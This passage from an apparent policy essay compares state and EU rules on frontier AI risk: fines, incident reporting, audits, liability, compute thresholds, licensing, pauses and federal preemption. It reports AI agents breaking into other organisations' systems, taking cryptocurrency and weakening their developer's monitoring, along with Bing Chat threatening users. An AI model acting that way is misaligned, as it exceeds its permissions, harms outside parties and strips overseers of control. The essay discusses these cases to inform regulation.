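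| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state fines are small. A company with $50 billion in revenue risks $1 million, or 0.002% of its revenue, for a first violation in any of the three states, and up to $1.5 billion in Europe. If hiding an incident would save the company $20 million and regulators would find out one time in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000 in California and up to $150 million in Europe, so only the European fine could outweigh the savings.

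Legislators weakened the American penalties during negotiations. SB 53's largest fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's bill originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra.

### Public expertise and testing

Governments can hire people who understand AI and have them test models. Casper and colleagues put a national AI institute first among 15 goals for producing evidence about AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise and a "world-class capability to evaluate AI systems" whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or in 2050. If the sceptics are right, the government will have wasted some money on salaries and computers.

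If the worried forecasters are right, testing prevents harm only when someone sees the results in time and has the power to act on them. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Evaluators therefore need access to it before it goes on sale. A government can close a testing institute quickly, but would take much longer to rebuild one.

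The American state laws require reports but do little to ensure that experts read them. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois sends them to its emergency management agency. New York is creating a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to pay that office's costs. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, a small expense for companies of this size. This arrangement would also make the office less vulnerable to the kind of funding loss that ended regular reviews of nutrition standards.

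### Incident reports, frameworks and whistleblowers

Casper and colleagues compare reporting rules to nutrition labels on food. They accept that poor understanding of a risk may be a reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to require reports sooner, because reports improve understanding.

Without disclosure rules, companies choose what to make public. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had caused it, so other developers couldn't learn from them.

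If the sceptics are right, reporting requirements will have caused developers little extra work. Under SB 53, a developer can put most of the required information in the "system card" that it may already publish with a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to risk assessments before any state required them.

How much harm the reports would prevent depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but most of those cases probably didn't qualify. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that takes cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet meets none of these criteria. The agents that weakened OpenAI's own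 monitoring come closest to qualifying, but the company could argue that the agents misread routine instructions and deceived nobody.

The deadlines have a similar gap. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes months to notice one can still meet the deadline. New York's 72 hours start when the developer either decides an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. That makes it harder to put off the decision, but neither law requires a developer to look for incidents promptly.

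California's legislators limited some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause harm. This reduces paperwork but omits the reports that would be most useful to people who fear a sudden catastrophe. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth launch after nine successful ones had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A rule that covered any break-in by an AI agent, or any attempt by one to switch off its monitoring, would add only a little paperwork for developers.

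The laws have also produced little public evidence so far. California's first summary of incidents is due at the start of 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and companies' individual reports are exempt from public records laws. Outsiders will learn how many incidents companies reported, but not whether companies left out any they should have included.

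Employees could help close that gap. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a substantial danger to the authorities, and a developer accused of retaliation has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and an engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

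### Independent audits

Under SB 315, a large developer has to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

California considered the same requirement and dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Illinois's audits start two years earlier, in 2028. If there are few competent auditors by then, developers may have to share them or accept less expert ones.

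The larger weakness is that the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, not whether its models are safe. A developer has to describe its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it will respond, so it could set lenient terms, follow them and pass. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks makes this worse, because it gives them a reason to promise less, such as "we will consider additional safeguards," which would be hard to break.

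Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a developer's documents with its competitors', so that an unusually weak framework would count against the company. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 had adopted the idea. State agencies could get some of the same effect by publishing the frameworks side by side.

Audits still do fairly well on the four questions. They cost a large developer little, they let outsiders check its claims, and a legislature can end them at any time. Against a severe risk, they would help mostly by exposing a company that wasn't doing what it had promised.

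### Liability and insurance

If companies had to pay for the harm their models cause, developers and their insurers would choose a forecast with their own money at stake, so the government wouldn't need to. An insurer that estimates a 0.1% chance a year of a $1 billion accident would charge at least $1 million a year, and one that estimates a 5% chance would charge at least $50 million. Developers that could show they were careful would pay less.

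Liability works worst for the disasters that forecasters disagree about most. A company worth $100 billion that caused $2 trillion of damage could pay for only a twentieth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent accidents on that scale. Liability also can't be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, the same difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor raised about forecasts.

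Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, but companies that expect lawsuits write less down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later be used against the company. They therefore want the law to require companies to create and keep such records.

The state laws add little liability. In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private citizens no right to sue. A victim would have to rely on ordinary law, such as a negligence claim. A stricter liability rule might prevent more accidents, but it would be harmful if the sceptics are right, because it could discourage inventors, as the prospect of liability did with medical implants.

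### Duties set by computing power

A threshold in computing operations decides who has to comply, so its merits depend on the duties attached to it. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for registration and reporting. They argue that if a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban would do real damage. They think a threshold may be the only practical way to choose which models to cover until governments can evaluate models well.

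The concern had been that thresholds would catch too many models, but by late 2026 the American one seemed to catch too few, since most of that year's Claude models fell below it by Anthropic's count. The state laws also count training after the first stage, so if Anthropic's count includes all of that training, the laws don't cover those models. Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" if even one of its models is above the threshold, but it has to publish reports and disclose incidents only for the models above it. The European threshold would cover any of the smaller models that used more than 10^25 operations.

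California's law requires a yearly review. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them. Only the legislature can change the threshold. A simpler fix would be to apply the reporting duties to every model that a large frontier developer releases, whatever its size. If the sceptics are right, this would take up some extra staff time at a few companies.

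The revenue limit leaves another gap, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train an extremely powerful model and still fall below $500 million. It would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it wouldn't need a safety framework.

### Licences, pauses and capability caps

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is closer to registration than to licensing, since the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. In Illinois the penalty for operating without filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

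A licensing system would require a regulator to judge a model safe before the developer could use or sell it. This could prevent a great deal of harm if the worried forecasters are right and the regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If it can't, it will approve nearly everything or hardly anything. So a government that might want licensing later has a reason to build up its testing institute first.

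Licensing could do serious harm if the sceptics are right. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation could impose compliance costs that favour established companies over start-ups, create barriers to open models, and limit the use of AI for defence. They add that nobody can count the innovations never pursued. Suppose approval took six months while the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months. The models on sale could then complete tasks only about a third as long as the developers' newest models could. If the licence applied only to sales, the developers would meanwhile be using their strongest models internally, with the least supervision.

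A pause, or a cap on how capable models may become, would sacrifice the most benefits if the danger is small and could prevent the most harm if it is large. Other countries would have to join, or one of them might build the dangerous model. A government can lift a pause at any time but can't recover the lost years. If chip makers kept selling chips during the pause, AI capabilities might jump when it ended. People would also learn little about AI's dangers from a pause unless researchers used the time to study existing models.

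Preparing for a pause is much less burdensome than imposing one. Casper and colleagues propose that developers document whether they can shut down the models they control. A government could also work out how to verify that a data centre has stopped training a model. These steps would give worried forecasters the option of a quick pause, which might otherwise take years to arrange, and sceptics would lose little by agreeing to them.

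### A bar on state laws

A federal law that prevents states from regulating AI has its own drawbacks and risks, even though it may look like a decision to wait. Supporters say it would spare companies fifty sets of rules. For the largest models, the saving would be modest today because the three state laws use the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical incident and require nearly the same reports. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". The saving would be larger if other states passed conflicting laws, or if the federal law also blocked state laws on subjects such as discrimination.

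A federal bar on state AI rules, with no federal rules in their place, would remove most of the binding duties on American developers even if the worried forecasters are right. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The bar would also cut off incident reports just as states begin to publish summaries of them. Congress could repeal a ten-year bar early, but if it did nothing, the bar would stay in place for the full ten years.

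The state laws already provide a less drastic way to avoid duplication. A developer can meet California's or New York's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal rule that is at least as strict and that the state has recognised. Illinois extends this to the rest of its law, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Congress could therefore replace much of what the states do by passing a federal law that meets these conditions.

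SB 53 prohibits California cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. This ban is much easier to defend because California adopted a statewide rule at the same time.

### Comparing the designs

| Policy | Cost if the risk is low | Harm prevented if the risk is high | Information produced | Ease of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public expertise and testing | Salaries and computers | None alone, but other rules depend on it | A lot | Easy, but slow to rebuild |
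| Incident reports, frameworks and whistleblower protection | Staff time | Some, and more if near misses count | A lot | Easy |
| Independent audits | Fees, heavier for smaller companies | Some, if auditors can judge the safeguards | A lot | Easy |
| Liability and insurance | Some useful products never appear | Moderate accidents more than the worst ones | Mixed | Easy to repeal, but lost work stays lost |
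| Duties set by computing power | Depends on the duty | Depends on the duty; misses dangerous smaller models | Little alone | Easy if an agency can change the number |
| Licensing | Delay and less competition | A great deal, if regulators can recognise danger | A lot | Hard once companies benefit from it |
| Pause or capability cap | Very high | The most, if other countries join | Little, unless researchers use the time | Easy to lift, but lost years stay lost |
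| Bar on state laws | Saves some paperwork | Removes existing protection | Reduces it | Hard during a fixed term |

Public testing, reporting and audits hold up best, because a government that adopts them loses little whether the risk turns out to be high or low. Licensing and pauses could prevent more harm but would be serious mistakes if the risk is low. These are judgments, and some would change with the details of the policy. Limiting liability to gross negligence, for example, would discourage fewer useful products but also prevent fewer accidents.

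### Where four lists overlap

People who disagree about the danger have proposed many of the same policies. Casper and colleagues' 15 goals include registering the most powerful models, assessing their risks inside and outside the company, monitoring them after release, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully met nine of the goals and partly met five, while the United States had fully met one, by having an AI safety institute. SB 53 has since covered roughly six more in California, though often with summaries rather than full documents.

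The seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments committed themselves made similar recommendations. Casper and colleagues point out that in 2024 the group called for incident reporting and monitoring without giving regulators a particular role. In 2025, with three more colleagues, the group recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also wanted stronger defences that would help even without AI, such as better cybersecurity and checks on suppliers of biological materials.

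Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that build "resilience", meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. These include more technical expertise in government, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. They also favour competition and open models, but accept that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Forecasters who worry about superintelligence would probably reject those two measures.

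Sarma and colleagues sort measures by how much their value depends on AI timelines. Expertise, evaluation, tracking of AI's abilities and forums for international coordination are worth having on any timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to helping workers makes sense only if they are long. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both commented on the RAND review, although this doesn't mean they endorsed it.

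All four lists include government expertise and better access to what developers know. Three include reporting of incidents or other harms and legal protection for outside researchers, at least as something developers should have a policy on. None includes a pause or a general licensing scheme.

The agreement among the four lists would be more impressive if separate groups had written them. Narayanan helped write two, most of the contributors are researchers who would benefit from more data, and nobody with views like Yudkowsky's worked on any of them. The contributors also agree more on the kind of measure than on how strict it should be. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept incident reporting because it would reveal everyday harms, while a worried forecaster would want it to reveal an AI deceiving its developer.

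The lists do show an omission in the laws. SB 53 does not protect outside researchers, although outsiders found several of the 2026 incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. Such research requires trying to get around safeguards, which developers' terms of service often forbid. Legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules and report what they find would impose almost no burden under any forecast.

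### Objections to the shared measures

Reporting and testing may be too slow if the shortest timelines are right. Illinois's first audits come in 2028, and Patel thinks AI may match the best human experts in every field by then. At the pace METR has recently measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about tenfold between annual audits. It would nearly double between the quarterly summaries California requires on risks from models that developers use internally.

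Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives before 2030. They conclude that governments should start at once with whatever they can do quickly. That is good advice for a government choosing among cheap measures, but it doesn't help someone who expects a catastrophe in 2028. For that person, the sensible policy may be one that sceptics would never accept, and no choice of rule removes that conflict.

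Even modest rules may also help large companies, since a fixed cost such as an audit takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. The revenue threshold protects smaller companies, but a developer takes on a whole set of duties once its sales pass $500 million. Lawmakers could phase the duties in, or charge fees in proportion to revenue. California's legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

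Some sceptics object that reporting rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if lawmakers found the reports persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't avoid collecting information because lawmakers might act on it. This is a sound answer, but reports can mislead as well as inform. A long list of trivial incidents might frighten lawmakers into passing a bad law, so regulators should publish the severity of incidents as well as their number.

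Worried forecasters fear that the shared measures will replace stronger ones. California rejected SB 1047 and then adopted a lighter law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the lighter law as a first step that would build evidence for later regulation, but the law doesn't require legislators to take the next step. New York's office must include any recommended changes in its annual report, and Illinois has a similar requirement, but legislators can ignore the recommendations. Sceptics would lose little if each recommendation required a public vote within, say, six months, because they could still vote no.
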